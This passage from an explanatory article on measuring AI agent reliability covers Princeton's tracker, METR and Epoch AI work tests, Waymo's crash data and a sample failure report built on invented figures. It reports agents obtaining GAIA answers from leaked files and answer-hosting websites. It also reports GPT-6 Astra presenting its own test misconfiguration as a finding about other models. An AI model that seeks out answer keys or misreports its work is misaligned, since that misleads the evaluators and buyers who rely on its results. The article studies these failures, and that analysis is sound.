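Princeton University's reliability tracker is far more open than a launch page. Readers can look up each agent's scores on all twelve measures, check the formulas and follow a public record of changes to the test software. This openness allowed four outside readers to find the error in the consistency formula. The group also discloses that OpenAI and Google, whose models it ranks, provided computing credits.

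When the group audited its scaffold, it found three ways for agents to get at the answers to GAIA, the benchmark of questions for a general assistant:

- Each task had a file that contained both the question and the correct answer. The scaffold passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder where the file was stored.
- The paths of attached files contained the name "GAIA", which revealed that the task came from a well-known benchmark.
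- The agents needed web access for many tasks, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosts a copy of the answers.

The group removed the answers from the GAIA files and the name from their paths, and blocked common sites that host the benchmark. The block can't cover copies that people later upload to new sites.

Leaks like these can raise a score substantially. An agent that can solve 60% of the questions and finds the answers to half of the rest scores 80%. Leaks also distort consistency scores, because an agent that finds the answer key every time looks perfectly steady and one that finds it only on some runs looks erratic. The audit also found faults that had lowered scores. For example, agents failed every task that involved an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. The group doesn't say how much each fix changed the results, so a reader can't tell whether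 the older GAIA scores were too high or too low overall.

The tracker is also out of date. The group has published only two rounds of results, and the second stops at models from May, so a buyer can't look up Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. The group itself recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch silent declines. MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code does this, though with far fewer measures.

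### When people judge the work

A score is useful to a buyer if it predicts how well the agent's work will hold up. METR tested this for SWE-bench Verified, whose automated grader runs tests on the agent's code, and published the results in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, reviewed 296 code changes by five models without being told who had written each one. The maintainers' approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than the grader's pass rate.

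That figure includes a correction for strict reviewers. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

METR's error margin of about 5 points leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% approval rate for human work. That rate is based on 47 changes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The two published gaps imply that the agents passed the grader on just under 60% of problems and that maintainers would have merged a little over 20% of the agents' work. Dividing that merge rate by 54% instead of 68% shrinks the gap to about 16 points, and dividing it by 80% widens the gap to almost 30, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

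Besides poor style, the maintainers objected to code that broke something else or didn't fix the problem. The agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. For these reasons, METR doesn't conclude that the agents can't meet the standard. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be subtracted from a late 2026 score.

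Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried agents on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, used 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

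The 65% is the share of grading criteria met, not the share of tasks completed acceptably. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on all of those tasks. If each task had ten criteria and an agent met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten on about 1% of tasks. To meet all ten on half of its tasks, it would have to meet each criterion about 93% of the time.

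One of the failures is hard for a manager to spot from the write-up alone. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six newer models in November and that none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A buyer who had looked only at the index would have expected them to perform about equally.

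The 17 points are a rough estimate because the test has only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin on the average gap is about ±17 points. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks makes the test harder over time, so the average doesn't estimate how much of Epoch AI's work an agent could take over.

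An index and a work test disagree partly because they cover different tasks. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a November benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. That ranking and Epoch AI's could both be right.

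Tests also define success differently. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test in which a program checks the final state of customer records, inboxes and calendars against fixed criteria. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* covers a test by the freelance marketplace Upwork on 322 real jobs, each with 5 to 20 acceptance criteria. An agent had to meet every critical criterion to complete a job. For the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an agent's work on an entire freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index started. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness,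 but note that the tasks are still tidier and more self-contained than a job.

Some users no longer rely on scores. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a marketing customer story, an employee of the coding company Cognition recalls models that did very well on a benchmark but failed in use. Cognition now has its best developers use each new model for a full day of real work. In late November, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and found them mostly negative. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. People who post their reactions aren't a representative sample, but the complaint fits Epoch AI's result better than the index score does.

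Published scores seem to show which models are broadly improving, and a buyer can use them to draw up a shortlist. They are much weaker evidence about which agent on the shortlist will do best at a particular job, and they don't show how often that agent will fail at it.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the kind of record that buyers of AI agents lack. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with an estimated 1,000 or more for human drivers.

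Anyone can download Waymo's mileage, a list of the crashes with their official report numbers, and notes on changes to the data and methods. Waymo updates the figures regularly. It published the previous set on June 24, covering more than 220 million miles through March (Waymo, 2026).

Crash reports are more useful when mileage is also available, because the two together give a crash rate. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an institute funded by US insurers, covers 736 crashes of self-driving cars from several companies. It gives crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available.

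Miles and crashes are much easier to define than an agent's tasks and failures. An odometer measures a mile the same way whoever is driving. A crash involves physical contact, usually leaves evidence, and often involves another person with good reason to report it. US regulators require companies with driverless cars to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers have them. An agent's run has no natural length, and two graders may disagree about whether it failed. A human failure rate is also seldom available for comparison. Few airlines, for example, know how often their own staff pay the wrong refund.

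Even so, Waymo's choices affect the result. Human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumed that 32% go unreported and raised the human injury rate to match. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's method makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction there is also 82%, which makes the main result more convincing.

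Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by all drivers' miles would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is. Comparing one agent's failures per task with another's failures per session is the same kind of mistake.

Averages hide differences here too. The reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles, mainly because the estimated human rate is far higher in San Francisco. Waymo also pools results from all its software versions. If the injury rate had doubled during the latest quarter, which accounts for about 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%, so the cumulative figure is a poor way to detect a recent rise in injuries. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether a new version is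 safe to release, and the crash record provides a check afterwards.

The record covers the whole service, including the people who assist the software. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, and the crash rate reflects that help. A published failure rate for the refund agent would likewise reflect the work of the staff who approve large refunds, so a buyer needs to know how often they intervene.

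### Should companies publish their failure rates?

The best argument for publishing metrics is that buyers can't compare agents without them. Each airline could run its own trial, but a small one can't afford to read thousands of conversations for every agent on the market. The insurers' study shows that when companies withhold the denominator, outsiders can count accidents but can't tell whose product is safer.

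Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes, as Princeton's readers did, and hold companies to their promises. If the refund agent's failure rate were public, a consumer group could ask why it had doubled since spring. A buyer can also delay installing an update after seeing other users' failure rates rise with it. MarginLab provides this kind of early warning for Claude Code.

Companies have reasons not to publish. Once customers choose agents by resolution rate, a seller can raise its rate by making it harder to reach a human or by quietly declining difficult requests before they count. An honest company can also lose out, because a buyer who simply counts reported problems might prefer a company that reports nothing. Claude Code, for example, was the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety fields, and it was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported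 security concerns.

Privacy and secrecy are more serious objections to publication for agents than for cars. A crash report can leave out the passenger's name, but a refund conversation is full of personal details, and even a short description of a rare failure could identify the customer. Detailed figures on volume and escalations would show competitors what the airline spends on staff. A list of the arguments that persuade the agent to break policy would help fraudsters.

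These objections are good reasons to withhold conversations and details of unfixed weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to withhold the definition of failure, the number of runs checked and the number that failed. An airline that considers its exact volume sensitive can publish a range. Gaming is harder to prevent, but it helps if someone outside the company picks the sample and the entry reports handovers alongside successes.

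False assurance is the hardest problem because even an accurate figure can cause it. Another airline may see a 1% failure rate on simple cancellations and let the agent handle disputed compensation claims, where nobody has measured its reliability. Withholding the figure wouldn't make that airline better informed, because it would probably rely on a benchmark score or the seller's word instead. It is better to publish the figure with enough detail about the conditions it was measured under for readers to see where it stops applying.

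### An entry for the refund agent

Published results often lack those conditions. In October, Epoch AI's reviewers rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and they couldn't reach a verdict on four others for lack of information. Epoch AI also describes a model whose average score over 16 runs of one test, 0.55, differed from scores published elsewhere. The group suspects that the test settings differed, but it couldn't identify the cause because testers often don't report the prompt or temperature they used.

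A useful entry for the airline's agent would fit on one page. With invented figures for 13 weeks of use at 20,000 runs a week, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and scope | June 1 to August 30; English-language refund chats; one run is one customer's request |
| System version | refund-agent 4.6 to July 19, 4.7 from July 20; same model throughout; change in 4.7: new system prompt |
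| Task mix | Cancellations 60%, delays and changed flights 30%, bookings paid partly with vouchers 10% |
| Number of runs | 260,000 in total; staff reviewed 6,500 chosen at random, 500 each week |
| Failure definition | Wrong amount or payee, skipped identity check, false statement about the rules, or needless handover; judged after any staff approval |
| Failure rate | 78 of 6,500, or 1.2% (95% interval 1.0% to 1.5%) |
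| By severity | Minor: 52. Moderate, such as a wrong amount: 26. Serious, meaning money or data sent to the wrong person: none in the sample, 2 known from complaints |
| By type of request | Cancellations 20 of 3,900; delays and changes 24 of 1,950; vouchers 34 of 650 |
| By version | 4.6: 35 of 3,500. 4.7: 43 of 3,000 |
| Repeated test | 200 recorded requests, five runs each; all five correct for 186 |
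| Interventions | 23,400 runs handed to staff; 21,400 refunds sent for approval, of which staff refused 640; staff also caught 34 of 40 fake improper refunds |
| Log access | Public: the counts above. Outside auditor: any runs it selects, with names removed |
| Corrections | October 6: nine skipped identity checks had passed review by mistake; failure rate raised from 1.1% to 1.2% |

Another airline can use the breakdown by request to estimate its own failure rate. Suppose 40% of its requests are cancellations, 20% concern delays and changes, and 40% involve vouchers. Its expected rate is

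0.4 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 1.2% + 0.4 × 5.2% = 2.5%,

about twice the headline figure. It might decide to use the agent for everything except vouchers. This assumes that its fare rules and customers resemble the first airline's, so it should still run a small trial.

The failure rate appears to have risen from 1.0% to 1.4% with version 4.7. The 95% margin on that difference is about ±0.5 points, so the rise could be chance. Customers might also have brought more voucher bookings in August. The entry isn't enough to tell whether the new version caused the rise, but it gives the airline a reason to replay the same recorded requests on both versions.

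The review found no serious failures in 6,500 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 2,200, or roughly 120 runs over the whole period. Complaints brought two serious failures to light, so the total is at least two. If the entry gave only "no serious failures found in review", a reader could easily think the agent is far safer than anyone has shown.

A buyer who wants to run the agent without approvals should also consider the 640 refunds that staff refused. If all of those refusals were justified, the failure rate without staff approval would have been about 1.4% instead of 1.2%, and the extra failures would all have been large payments. The test with fake refunds suggests that staff catch about 85% of improper ones, so their approval is useful here.

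At four minutes per run, reviewing the sample takes about 430 hours, or roughly one full-time employee's work for the quarter. An airline that handles 260,000 requests in that time can afford this, but a business with a few hundred cannot. Smaller businesses would have to pool their results or rely on the seller, who could collect reviewed runs from many customers and publish one entry for each common type of task.
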